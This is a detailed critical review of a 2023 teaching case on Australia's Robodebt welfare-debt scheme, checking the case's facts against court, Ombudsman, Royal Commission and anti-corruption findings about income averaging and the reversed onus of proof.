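# The Robodebt teaching case by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and co-authors

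## Robodebt and the research behind the case, 2015 to 2022

*Managing unintended consequences of algorithmic decision-making* is a teaching case about Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to raise and recover debts for supposed welfare overpayments. Its authors are Tapani Rinta-Kahila, Ida Someh, Nicole Gillespie and Marta Indulska of the University of Queensland and Shirley Gregor of the Australian National University. The seven-page case, dated 30 March 2023, appeared in the *Journal of Information Technology Teaching Cases*.

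A teaching case is a story, usually true, written for a classroom. Students get the events, the people, enough quoted material to argue from, and a task. In a research article, researchers pose a question, explain how they gathered the evidence and defend an answer. Teaching case writers leave the answer out because students are supposed to produce it. They still need to get facts such as dates right, but a missing explanation may well be deliberate.

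In the teaching case, students have to analyse Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian welfare benefits, as a sociotechnical system, and then answer four questions about what went wrong. A sociotechnical system is an organisation whose social parts (people, structure) and technical parts (tasks, technology) are connected, so a change to one part requires changes in the others. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues present Robodebt as an example of algorithmic decision-making (ADM), which they define as handing decisions once made by people to an automated system, whether it follows fixed rules or uses AI.

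### The scheme from 2015 to 2019

The Department of Human Services (DHS), now Services Australia, ran Robodebt through Centrelink. DHS had been comparing welfare records with the wages that employers reported to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) since 2004. Richard Glenn, then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (the independent office that investigates complaints about federal agencies), reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) that the comparison turned up roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Checking them by hand was expensive, so staff investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. DHS held records of all the discrepancies from 2010–11 onwards, and in February 2015 it proposed an online process to go through the whole backlog.

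The government adopted the proposal in its 2015–16 Budget. According to The Mandarin's *Robodebt, algorithmic accountability and the law of averages*, the measure gave DHS A$204.9 million over five years, and the government expected net savings of A$1.5 billion over four years, partly from improvements at other agencies.

DHS also ran a pilot, which began in April 2015 according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. Glenn describes two phases. The first covered 1,000 people drawn from those with debts for 2010–11, and the second covered 1,600 people across three financial years. Both relied on letters and phone calls, and staff calculated the debt before or during the call. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues complain that DHS did not test or pilot the system properly. On this evidence they are right, because the pilot did not test the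 website that people would have to use a year later.

In the pilot, 69.6 per cent of interventions ended in a debt, averaging A$2,546.21. This rate doesn't show how many people had actually been overpaid, because only 40 per cent of people contacted DHS after the first letter, and half of those chose to go ahead with the tax office's figures. That leaves about one person in five who might have provided different figures. DHS also recorded a low appeal rate, about 2 per cent, but this means little when most people never got in touch. Review officers varied or set aside the decisions in seven of the first eight appeals they finished, mostly because of slight miscalculations. The pilot's final report is dated 25 August 2015, eight weeks after DHS began rolling out the new approach.

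That rollout began on 1 July 2015 with what Glenn calls an interim process. Staff took 100,000 discrepancies and did by hand what the software would later automate. The software, the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), started with about 1,000 cases in July 2016 and went into full operation that September. DHS expected to make about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, nearly forty times the old yearly number.

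DHS revised the system more than once after the public outcry that summer. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guidance page for its staff, lists two later versions, Employment Income Confirmation and Check and Update Past Income. Glenn dates the first changes to early 2017, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues place two enhanced versions between April 2017 and October 2018. In November 2019, while a Federal Court test case was going against it, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

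The teaching case misdates both the government and the crackdown when it says that in 2016 "a newly elected government initiated a crackdown on welfare payments". According to Moynihan's *Robodebt*, the conservative government came to power in 2013 under Tony Abbott with a pledge to recover overpaid benefits. Voters re-elected it in July 2016. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, or NACC (2026), which investigated six people over the scheme, dates the process that led to Cabinet approval to 2014–15. The error is understandable because an election and the full launch of the OCI fell within a few months of each other. One of the case's own sources, a newspaper-style essay by the legal scholar Terry Carney, also blames the 2016 election in its title.

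The starting year does affect what students can work out, however. Students who begin the story in 2016 can blame a new government and a new computer system, but those who begin in 2015 have to explain why staff spent a year producing the same kind of debt by hand, under a government already in office. The roots may go back further. Australian National University's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, which summarises research by Jacob Priergaard, describes officials extending welfare compliance measures almost every year for about thirty years, because the budget process required them to offset new spending. On that account, neither the election nor the software was the main cause.

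### Income averaging

Staff in 2015, and the OCI from 2016, used income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly over fortnights and treated the result as what the person earned in each. DHS needed a step like this because Centrelink pays benefits by the fortnight and reduces them according to what the recipient earned in that fortnight, while the ATO held a total for the year.

An invented and simplified example shows what can go wrong. A student works for the first half of the year and earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. Then the job ends, and the student studies for the other 13 fortnights, on benefits, with no earnings. The student reports all of this correctly. The ATO's record shows A$26,000 for the year, and suppose it also shows the job as lasting all year. Averaging gives:

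A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

Now suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. For each fortnight of study, the system works out a reduction that should never have applied:

(A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450

Over 13 fortnights on benefits, that adds up to a false overpayment of A$5,850, although the student owes nothing. Averaging also understates the student's earnings in the first half of the year, but this doesn't offset the false overpayment because the student received no benefits in those months.

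The accuracy of a debt could depend on a date that a payroll office had entered years earlier. Glenn explains that the OCI spread earnings over the period for which the employer told the ATO the person had worked, not automatically over the whole year. If the employer in the example had given the right end date, the A$26,000 would have been spread over the 13 fortnights worked and no false debt would have appeared.

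Deanna Amato, who brought the 2019 test case, had an experience much like the example. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, quotes Amato's evidence in The Conversation (2023) that Amato had worked full-time for the first six months of a financial year, then stopped to study on a student payment, and that the department averaged the earnings over all twelve months.

Averaging can also favour the recipient. Someone on benefits for two fortnights might earn A$400 in one and nothing in the other. Under the invented rule, the correct reduction is A$150. Averaging puts A$200 in each fortnight, which reduces the benefit by A$50 each time, or A$100 in total. Glenn mentions such cases alongside others in which averaging overstated the debt. The serious false debts arise when averaging moves wages from months off benefits into months on them. They also arise when someone earns more in one fortnight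 than is needed to reduce that fortnight's benefit to zero, and averaging spreads the excess into the fortnights around it.

Averaging is safe only when earnings are steady, and the method assumed they were, but hardly anyone in the target group had steady earnings. Whiteford analysed departmental data for 2010–11 to 2018–19. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year, compared with about 5 per cent on Newstart, the main unemployment payment, and between 5 and 10 per cent on parenting payments. More than 80 per cent of those whose income varied had periods when it differed from their own average by over A$200 a fortnight. These figures do not give a rate of false debts, because many people with uneven earnings had also misreported them.

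DHS had reason to know this. Glenn reports that its older guidelines allowed compliance officers to apportion annual earnings only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted". From July 2015, DHS ordinarily apportioned earnings when people did not reply or replied incompletely.

The system divided, compared and subtracted according to rules that people had written, and a clerk with a calculator would have reached the same A$5,850. It did not use machine learning to find patterns in past cases or estimate how likely a person was to have been overpaid, so students will not find the cause of its failures in an opaque model or biased training data. Gregor made a similar point to the Australian National University, describing Robodebt as a case of "relatively well-known technologies" leading to disastrous effects.

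### From research article to teaching case

The same five authors had already published their own explanation in *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh et al., 2022), which asked how a government algorithmic decision-making programme could become destructive to society and stay in operation. The *European Journal of Information Systems* published the article online in 2021 and in print in 2022.

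The research is a case study of a single programme, and the evidence from it that reached the wider public comes largely from documents. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022), a plain-language account of the findings, cites a DHS risk management plan that recognised only the risk of insufficient resources. It also cites the Australian Council of Social Service, the peak welfare body, which warned of hardship, and the government's Digital Transformation Agency, which complained that DHS had "locked out" the agency's staff.

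Two bodies of theory organise this material, systems thinking and organisational limits. Systems thinking means studying how the parts of an organisation affect one another, as when distressed callers overload staff. Organisational limits are constraints on what people and systems in an organisation can do. The university's account gives three examples: the design of a technical system limits its performance, managers' policies limit what workers may do, and cultural and political biases limit how rationally managers decide. Robodebt had all three. The software could handle only simple work histories, staff had orders to send people back to the website, and ministers had promised savings from a crackdown on fraud.

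Rinta-Kahila and colleagues combine the two into a model with three stages, in which a destructive programme is initiated, sustained and finally delegitimised, losing its claim to be acceptable. For the first stage, the University of Queensland stresses tunnel vision, in which decision-makers saw welfare recipients as suspected cheats and concentrated on financial targets. For the second, it stresses lock-in, where the money and political credit already committed to a course make it hard to abandon. The researchers present these mechanisms as generalisable, but one programme is weak evidence for that. It can show that tunnel vision, lock-in and a destructive programme occurred together in Australia. Learning how often the first two lead to the third would require studying comparable schemes, including ones that officials stopped early.

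The teaching case keeps the story from the 2022 article but drops most of the theory. It still covers averaging, the missing consultation, the withdrawal of human staff and the legal challenges, and even uses "Delegitimization" as a heading. It omits the three-stage model and the ideas of organisational limits, tunnel vision and lock-in. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that those in charge showed "unshakeable commitment to the system", but leave students to explain why. They replace the model with one short paragraph on sociotechnical systems, with references going back to Harold Leavitt's work of 1964. This is a sensible choice for a classroom, although students can find the researchers' own explanation in the 2022 article, which is in the reference list.

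The case draws on published material. Its official sources are two Ombudsman reports, from 2017 and 2019, and a Senate committee's 2017 report. Much of the detail comes from three submissions to that committee, by the Community and Public Sector Union, which represented Centrelink staff; Victoria Legal Aid; and #NotMyDebt, an online movement that collected recipients' stories. Press reports, mainly from the ABC and *The Guardian*, cover the politics and the court proceedings, and Carney and Whiteford contribute legal and policy commentary.

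These sources are good on what it was like to receive a letter or answer the phones, but they cannot show how common each experience was, because people with bad experiences had the most reason to write in. They are weaker on what ministers and senior officials knew. The Ombudsman's office depended heavily on what DHS chose to give it, and unions and legal services were not present at the government's internal discussions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme could compel witnesses and demand documents, but it was still at work when the authors finished. They mention that the government set it up in 2022, and they cite one newspaper report from its hearings in January 2023. Holmes delivered the commission's report on 7 July 2023, a little over three months after the case was published.

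## The case as published in March 2023: design choices and the reversed onus of proof

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues start their list of failures with the groups DHS left out when it designed the OCI: the ATO, legal experts, the Digital Transformation Agency and public sector unions. They quote Glenn, who found that DHS's planning had not ensured that it consulted all the relevant outside groups. Glenn took the confused public statements by journalists and others about the scheme as proof. This supports the general complaint, but it doesn't show that DHS left out each of the four groups.

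The Royal Commission concluded that the ATO had tried to find out more about the scheme and that DHS had not been open with it, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, passages that the advocacy group Self Employed Australia copied from the final report. The ATO was also partly at fault, since one of its officials told the commission that it had taken no specific steps to assure itself that every use of its data was lawful. The case's claim that legal experts were not consulted is too simple, because the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for social security law, had legal advice from 2014 and later tried to keep it from the Ombudsman.

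Rinta-Kahila and co-authors also say that nobody tested whether the system would overcalculate debts. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, names Tenille Collins, an assistant director in DHS's compliance branch, who expressed reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing behind the proposal. In a passage that Self Employed Australia reproduces, the commission calls the results of the 2015 pilot "alarming", because at full scale 60 per cent of interventions could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate, since they were based on averages. More testing might not have helped, because DHS already had a bad result and its managers were counting completed reviews and savings.

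DHS rolled out the OCI in a hurry, the case continues, despite warnings from Centrelink staff. The quotation that follows is from a customer-service officer who first heard of the initiative on television, so it is evidence of poor communication and not of warnings. The Royal Commission found the warnings. Among the passages in Self Employed Australia is a summary of a whistle-blower's complaint from January 2017, which lists five errors:

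- counting income twice after misidentifying an employer or a type of income
- including income that should not have counted
- miscalculating what Centrelink had paid the person
- charging a recovery fee where none applied
- giving compliance officers instructions that kept them from correcting mistakes

A media statement called the claims "incorrect". DHS still introduced a manual check, which the commission took as a tacit admission that some of the staff were right.

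Rinta-Kahila and colleagues next discuss the problem of comparing annual tax data with fortnightly welfare records. They call Centrelink's fortnightly figures "accurate", which is an overstatement because recipients reported the figures themselves and some made mistakes. They also note that the system did not check for differences in how the two agencies recorded an employer's name. This could lead to the first error the whistle-blower described, counting the same income twice. For example, if a student reports A$400 from a café under its trading name, and the tax record shows the same A$400 under the name of the company that owns it, a system that treats these as two jobs will count A$800.

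The last group of failures concerns the letters. DHS sent them without anyone checking the calculation, and many went to addresses that people had left. The letters did not explain averaging or give the compliance helpline's number. Staff had instructions to direct people to the website instead of looking into their cases, and could not always explain a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* largely matches this account, except that it describes letters as lacking contact numbers only during certain periods.

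### How a mismatch became a debt

Together these choices reversed the onus of proof: recipients had to show that they owed no debt, when the agency should have had to show that they did. Murphy (2021) describes the process in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment approving a class action settlement. When the data suggested an overpayment, but before anyone had established that the person owed anything, the system generated a letter telling them that the ATO's information differed from what they had told Centrelink. They had to confirm or update the figures by a set date, or DHS would rely on the ATO's.

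If the person sent nothing, or not enough, the system assumed that their earlier reports were wrong and that they had earned the ATO's total in equal fortnightly amounts. It calculated a debt on that assumption and sent a demand. A failure to reply therefore counted as evidence of a debt, even though people whose letters went to an old address were unlikely to reply.

Self Employed Australia reproduces the commission's explanation that DHS also averaged the income of people who replied and agreed with the ATO's figure. For many people that figure was correct as a total for the year, so a recipient who had reported honestly every fortnight could confirm it and end up with a false debt. This is why it mattered so much that the letters left out the averaging method.

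To disprove the debt, the person needed payslips or bank statements, sometimes from five years earlier, which they had been given no reason to keep. DHS could have required employers and banks to produce the same records. People who did not disprove the debt faced a 10 per cent penalty. Those still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayments before DHS began withholding part of their income. DHS could take former recipients' tax refunds or pass their debts to private collectors.

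The teaching case describes the earlier practice in one clause, as phoning citizens and employers for "clarification" when appropriate. The Royal Commission identified five changes, which the table summarises from extracts in Self Employed Australia.

| | Earlier practice | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| ATO income data | A reason to look into a file | The main source on income, enough for a debt without confirmation from the employer or recipient |
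| Enquiries | Compliance officers examined the file, dealt with the recipient and used legal powers to question employers | Recipients had to contradict the ATO's figure or face a debt |
| Averaging | Limited use, often after the recipient agreed that it matched their real income | Automatic unless DHS received and accepted other information |
| Staff | Officers took part in reviews | Mostly online, with as little staff involvement as possible |
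| Period covered | One year at a time | Several years, going back about five |

The policy proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 nonetheless said there would be "no change to how income is assessed". The commission thought staff had probably already found most of the overpayments by reviewing about 20,000 files for each past year. If so, DHS was demanding more from people who were less likely to owe anything.

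DHS defended this approach to the Ombudsman in 2018, saying that averaging used the best available evidence and was applied only when customers had not taken the opportunity to provide information. An agency needs some way to deal with people who ignore its letters, or people would benefit from ignoring them. But averaged data was not the best available evidence, because DHS could have asked the employer.

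### Harm to recipients and staff

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that DHS had collected about A$865 million by the end of 2018. Murphy, counting only averaged debts, reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

According to the case, people with volatile incomes and many past employers were the worst affected, because averaging was most likely to misstate their incomes and they had the most payslips to find. Deductions and debt collectors added to the stress, which for some people became a mental, social or financial crisis. The authors mention depression, anxiety and fear, and then suicidal thoughts, quoting a student who had felt alone before learning how widespread the letters were. They introduce this passage with the word "shockingly" and provide neither a warning nor details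 of support services.

Rinta-Kahila and co-authors do not mention any deaths. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after DHS raised alleged debts against them, and it found that these deaths never led DHS or DSS to review the scheme as a whole. Murphy also records a mother's account of her son's death after a demand for money that she said he did not owe. These accounts establish that deaths followed debt notices, but not what caused each one.

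Centrelink's staff suffered as well. More people than the agency had prepared for phoned or came in because they could not make sense of the website, and staff had orders to send them back to it. The case describes overwork, low morale, angry customers and resignations. Managers offered training in handling aggression and negotiated to avert a strike. Most of this comes from the union, which was not a neutral source, but Macdonald reports similar evidence from the Royal Commission, where anonymous public servants described feeling silenced when they raised concerns, and some of them left the public service.

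### The onus in law and Amato v Commonwealth

Critics attacked the reversed onus long before a court examined the scheme. In 2017 a Senate committee expressed concern that DHS had made people show that they did not owe a purported debt, and accepted that this had taken them considerable effort. The committee could not settle the legal question, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues quote its view that there "may be no basis in law" for the demand. It wanted the scheme suspended until DHS had dealt with this and other basic problems.

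The case cites Terry Carney, who had heard Robodebt appeals as a tribunal member, for the statement that "the courts" found the system unlawful because it placed an onus on citizens to disprove a debt. However, the cited article appeared in the first 2019 issue of the *Alternative Law Journal*, months before the test case ended, so it can support the argument about the onus but not a claim about what a court decided.

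The teaching case also wrongly attributes the ruling to a "state court". Deanna Amato's test case was in the Federal Court in Melbourne. The teaching case also wrongly gives September 2019 as the start of the proceedings, which had already begun when DHS returned Amato's money in August.

Brumby-Rendell (2019), in *Written Submissions of the Applicant*, describes how Amato's debt arose under Employment Income Confirmation, the version that replaced the OCI. A registered letter to Amato's old address came back in October 2017 marked "return to sender", and DHS kept writing to that address for most of the next year. This version involved a compliance officer, but officers were instructed to treat averaged ATO data as "suitable information" and to exclude the income a person had reported unless DHS had previously verified it. After two unanswered phone calls, an officer noted: "Because customer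 failed to answer both attempts, match data will be applied". The teaching case laments the absence of human involvement, but here an officer was involved and it made no difference, because the officer was not free to weigh the evidence on the recipient's side.

DHS first claimed A$2,924.28 plus a penalty. That was about A$42 more than all the student benefits it had paid Amato for the period, because it had included a fortnight for which it had paid nothing. Amato learned of the debt only after DHS had taken a tax refund of A$1,709.87. Once Amato sued, DHS asked the employer and the bank for records, which showed that it had overpaid Amato by A$1.48 in one fortnight but underpaid Amato by A$485.16 overall. "Centrelink will make you jump through hoops to prove your innocence," Amato said, as reported in The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019).

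The legal argument in Brumby-Rendell starts from the Social Security Act, under which an overpayment is a debt only if the person was not entitled to the money. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight. Before demanding repayment, an officer had to determine that a debt existed, as judges had held in 1982 in *Director-General of Social Services v Hangan*, a case about overpaid child endowment. That determination needed a rational basis, and a yearly total did not provide one because it did not show when in the year the person had earned the money. Making the recipient disprove the averaged figure therefore reversed the burden of proof, which nothing in the Act allowed DHS to do.

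The government gave in before a full hearing. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) says the government conceded that it had acted unlawfully in averaging Amato's income, adding a penalty and seizing the refund. Victoria Legal Aid had also argued the reversed onus separately, but the *Explainer* does not list it among the concessions. Carney (2019) wrote that the government was "conceding all points", which is true of the result but obscures the absence of a specific concession on the onus.

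On 27 November 2019 Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to. According to Murphy, the orders declared the demand invalid because the decision-maker's information could not have satisfied anyone that Amato owed the debt. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* quotes the central finding, that there was "no probative material" (nothing tending to prove the point) to support the assumption of equal fortnightly earnings. The teaching case therefore gives the wrong ground for the orders. It also overstates their scope, since they dealt with one person's debt and no judge had to choose between competing arguments. The conclusion about averaging does not depend on the government's consent, however, because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also found, after hearing evidence, that averaging, as DHS used it, did not comply with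 the Act.

Robodebt both lacked evidence for its debts and reversed the onus of proof, so the two faults are easy to confuse. If DHS had accepted that it must prove every debt and had offered the averaged figure as proof, the onus would have been in the right place, but the debt would still have failed. If DHS had instead done no calculation and told people to prove that they were entitled to their benefits in 2011 or pay them back, it would have reversed the onus without any averaging. In Robodebt, the reversed onus hid the lack of evidence, because a recipient's failure to reply seemed to confirm a figure that proved nothing by itself.

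The distinction mattered to people who did find their payslips. The 2021 settlement included declarations, again by consent, that averaged debts were invalid where the government had neither evidence of steady earnings nor any other basis for assuming them. About 202,000 of the 648,000 class action members received no money from the settlement, largely because DHS had worked out their debts from documents they had supplied. Their lawyers argued that the unlawful process tainted these debts too. Murphy thought this argument would probably fail at trial, but did not rule on it. On that view, people who spent weeks finding old payslips for DHS could be left with a valid debt, even though averaged debts were cancelled for people who never opened the letters.

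## The case's account of failed oversight, and what inquiries found from 2023 to 2026

Journalists, recipients and Centrelink staff had made the OCI's faults public by January 2017, but DHS kept raising debts from averaged income until November 2019. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe those years as a series of failed attempts to stop the practice. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, insisted the system was working. The Ombudsman recommended improvements, and a Senate committee called for a suspension. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which reviewed individual government decisions, repeatedly overturned debts, but DHS accepted the rulings without applying them to other people's debts. The researchers wrote before the Royal Commission reported, so they could describe what each body did but not how much officials had hidden from it.

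### Ministers and the legal advice of 2014

The legal doubts were about two years old when Tudge defended the scheme. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) traces them to June 2014, when DHS compliance staff proposed averaging and cited a section of the Social Security Act that they thought allowed it, but which covered only particular circumstances. DSS lawyers advised later that year that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". DHS also had a warning in its own 2014 analysis, in which just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, although the summary doesn't give the size of the differences.

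DHS responded by removing references to "smoothing", "averaging" and the need for new legislation from a draft brief to Scott Morrison, then social services minister. The version Morrison signed on 20 February 2015 did mention legislative change but did not make the reason obvious. The proposal Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved on 25 March disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

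The case's phrase for those in charge, "unshakeable commitment", needs qualifying, because ministers in 2017 were defending a measure that Cabinet had approved on a misleading description, and DHS was still giving Tudge some inaccurate information. But they had enough information to prompt questions. The commission found that Christian Porter, then social services minister, knew about the averaging and should have asked for any legal advice DSS held. Tudge made the website easier to use, partly to save face, but did not change the averaging or the reversed onus, even after the head of the Australian Council of Social Service raised both. The commission accepted that Tudge felt bound by Cabinet's decision, but did not think this excused him from investigating the problems and taking them to a more senior minister.

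### How DSS misled the Ombudsman

According to the teaching case, the Ombudsman "did not take a stance" on whether DHS could lawfully shift the onus. The Royal Commission's findings help explain why. DSS officials, including deputy secretary Serena Wilson, met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017 and did not mention the 2014 advice. DSS then obtained a second advice, from one of the lawyers who had written the first, that supported averaging as a last resort. The commission considered the second advice wrong and thought that a colleague had put pressure on the lawyer.

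On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked DSS about the legal basis for averaging, and Wilson decided to withhold the 2014 advice. But DHS had separately given the office the brief that Morrison signed, which referred to legislative change, so the office asked again. On 1 March DSS sent both advices and falsely claimed that DHS had adjusted the proposal after DSS raised its concerns. It withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the 2014 advice was about essentially the same scheme.

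The Ombudsman's office had the unfavourable advice several weeks before it published its report in April, and deception explains only part of its silence. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee noted in *Introduction and key issues*, its report on a bill to strengthen the Ombudsman's powers, that the office never used its power to compel documents. The office had also drafted a passage on legality. According to The Canberra Times, the commission found that Glenn should have kept this passage in the published report, and that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it helped the scheme's defenders deflect criticism.

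In Glenn's defence, an ombudsman cannot settle a point of law as a court can, and Glenn had two conflicting pieces of legal advice and a written assurance from the head of DSS, Finn Pratt, that the scheme met legislative requirements. But the report could have told readers that the law was in doubt. Instead it carried Pratt's letter as an appendix, and both departments went on citing it. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of its Robodebt investigation, still states in its background section that the Ombudsman "determined" that the OCI complied with legislative requirements. Pratt made that claim, and the Royal Commission criticised Glenn for abstaining from comment.

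The teaching case relies on the 2017 report, and some of the material it uses is reliable. Glenn's description of how the software handled dates and employers' names doesn't depend on what DSS said about the law. The quotation that treats confused press coverage as proof of poor consultation is less reliable, because it resembles what the DHS secretary, Kathryn Campbell, was telling staff in January 2017 about misrepresentations in the media. Nobody has shown that DHS wrote that sentence. However, InDaily's *Robodebt officials 'co-wrote' Ombudsman's report* (December 2022) covered evidence that senior DHS officials "effectively co-wrote" the report, and a former official, Jason McNamara, admitted trying to influence it. Rinta-Kahila and co-authors cite press coverage from the following month, so they could have warned students about the source.

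### The Senate committee and the revised versions

The Senate committee came closest to the truth in 2017, when it raised doubts about the onus of proof. But it could only recommend suspending the scheme, and the government continued it. The Royal Commission added little on this point because parliamentary privilege limited its use of evidence about the committee's inquiry.

DHS revised the scheme instead. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues list better letters that disclosed the averaging, clearer web pages, extra helpline staff, training and consultation with welfare groups. In 2019 the Ombudsman's office found "significant progress". The office was checking whether DHS had carried out the 2017 recommendations, so it could report a good result even if the scheme was unlawful. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues recognise this and point out that the wrong estimates and the reversed onus of proof remained.

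According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, between February and August 2017 DHS stopped applying averaged data to people who had received a first letter but had not finished their review. DHS also added a manual step before any averaging. The commission thought Tudge made such changes partly to repair the scheme's image. Deanna Amato's debt shows that an officer could do little at that step.

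The case presents the extra staff as an improvement in service, but the commission traced them to the failure of the online system. The government had to give up the idea that people would complete nearly all reviews on a website. It did not want to employ more public servants, so from 2018 DHS brought in workers from labour hire companies. By then the promised savings were out of reach, because DHS had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size.

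### The tribunal rulings that DHS did not appeal

The case reports that the AAT "consistently" found for people who challenged their debts, and quotes Terry Carney's complaint that Centrelink accepted each loss and changed nothing for people who had not appealed. The Royal Commission found documents that support Carney. On 8 March 2017, while the Ombudsman's report was still in draft, the AAT ruled that income averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence for a debt. DHS did not appeal. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed its appeals branch, accepted at the commission that not appealing amounted to admitting the ruling was correct. By 18 May a summary had reached Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal.

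Not appealing was convenient for DHS because the tribunal's ruling bound it only in that one case, whereas an appeal might have taken the question to a court whose decision would have applied to everyone. The tribunal also heard only from people who knew how to reach it. #NotMyDebt told the Senate committee that many people struggled with the reviews and appeals, "if indeed they know how to seek any of these". In helping people challenge their debts, the movement did some of the work that Centrelink should have done.

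DHS had further chances to reconsider. In February 2018 Musolino told the new secretary, Renée Leon, about a critical decision by Carney. When Leon asked, "Did we make an error?", Musolino answered that DHS had not. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent DSS draft advice on whether averaging was lawful, and DHS kept averaging for another fifteen months. The government finally changed course because of the Amato case and, NACC adds, because its own Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process did not comply with the law.

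### Carney's "dismissal" and other reprisals

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues write that Carney was "abruptly dismissed" from the AAT in September 2017. According to the headline of the *Guardian* article they cite, Carney ruled against the scheme five times and "lost AAT job". That wording could equally describe a sacking or a government decision not to renew a term. The sequence is suspicious, but they should not claim more than their source supports.

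In its other example, a blogger criticised a debt and Centrelink then gave the blogger's personal information to another writer. The authors add that no sanctions followed, and cite an article headlined "Government cleared of privacy breach in robodebt row". The case should have told students about the clearance, though conduct can comply with privacy law and still be wrong. The Royal Commission's criticism was more serious than the case's and was directed at the minister. It found that Tudge abused ministerial power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage complaints.

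It is still unresolved whether staff faced reprisals for taking part in the Royal Commission. In July 2026, Neilson (2026) reported that a staff member alleged she was mistreated for doing so, in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*.

### The NACC's findings and the sealed chapter

Holmes put the referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter to avoid prejudicing later court cases. The NACC at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision. A deputy commissioner ran the investigation from April 2025 and heard evidence in private from all six people and 33 other witnesses. The NACC published the results on 11 March 2026, and the government released the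 sealed chapter the next day, as reported in Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

| Person and role at the time | Main allegation in the sealed chapter | NACC finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, DHS general manager | Helped to word a Cabinet proposal that hid the averaging | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, DSS deputy secretary | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
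| Catherine Halbert, senior DSS official | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, DHS chief counsel | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, DHS secretary | Took part in misleading Cabinet, and stopped work on a legal advice and a consultants' report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, social services minister | May have known that the proposal would mislead Cabinet, or avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

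The public report of 2023 already described most of the underlying events. The sealed chapter adds the names of the people referred and the exact allegations. The public also knew in 2023 that Holmes had also sent material to the federal police, the public service commissioner and other bodies, and all the resulting investigations have finished. Students would benefit from reading the chapter beside the NACC's report, because the NACC had more evidence and did not find corruption in four of the six cases. For instance, the Royal Commission inferred that Campbell had told PricewaterhouseCoopers not to deliver its report. The NACC demanded the firm's records and received eight documents, none of which recorded such an instruction.

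The NACC referred no one for prosecution. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. The NACC concluded that there was not enough admissible evidence against either Withnell or Wilson, since their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that anti-corruption bodies can force people to answer questions even if the answers incriminate them, and in return prosecutors cannot use those answers against them.

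The two commissions differ most sharply over Morrison. Both had the February 2015 brief, which mentioned legislative change, and the March Cabinet proposal, which did not. The Royal Commission thought that a minister who had seen the brief could not accept the proposal without asking what had changed. The NACC held that Morrison was entitled to rely on the departments. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the result and argued that it also vindicated evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice, which Holmes had called untrue. The Monash article objects that the NACC's approach lets a minister escape blame by saying "I was not advised". The objection has force as a complaint about ministerial responsibility, but the NACC had to decide the narrower question of whether Morrison had acted corruptly.

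### The A$1.8 billion "payment" and the second settlement

The case cites no source for its figure of A$865 million collected by DHS by the end of 2018. The New Daily's *'Gross betrayal': Civil and criminal prosecutions in Robodebt fallout* (2023) puts wrongful recoveries for the whole scheme at just over A$750 million. The larger figure probably includes debts that DHS calculated from payslips and other documents. If so, both figures can be right, but A$865 million is not the amount taken unlawfully.

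The case also says that the government settled the class action "with an AU$1.8 B payment". The University of Queensland more carefully calls the settlement "worth at least A$1.8 billion". Murphy's figures from 2021 allow a rough breakdown:

- about A$751 million in refunds of money already taken
- A$112 million in compensation
- about A$1,012 million in debts that the government had claimed but not collected, and now gave up

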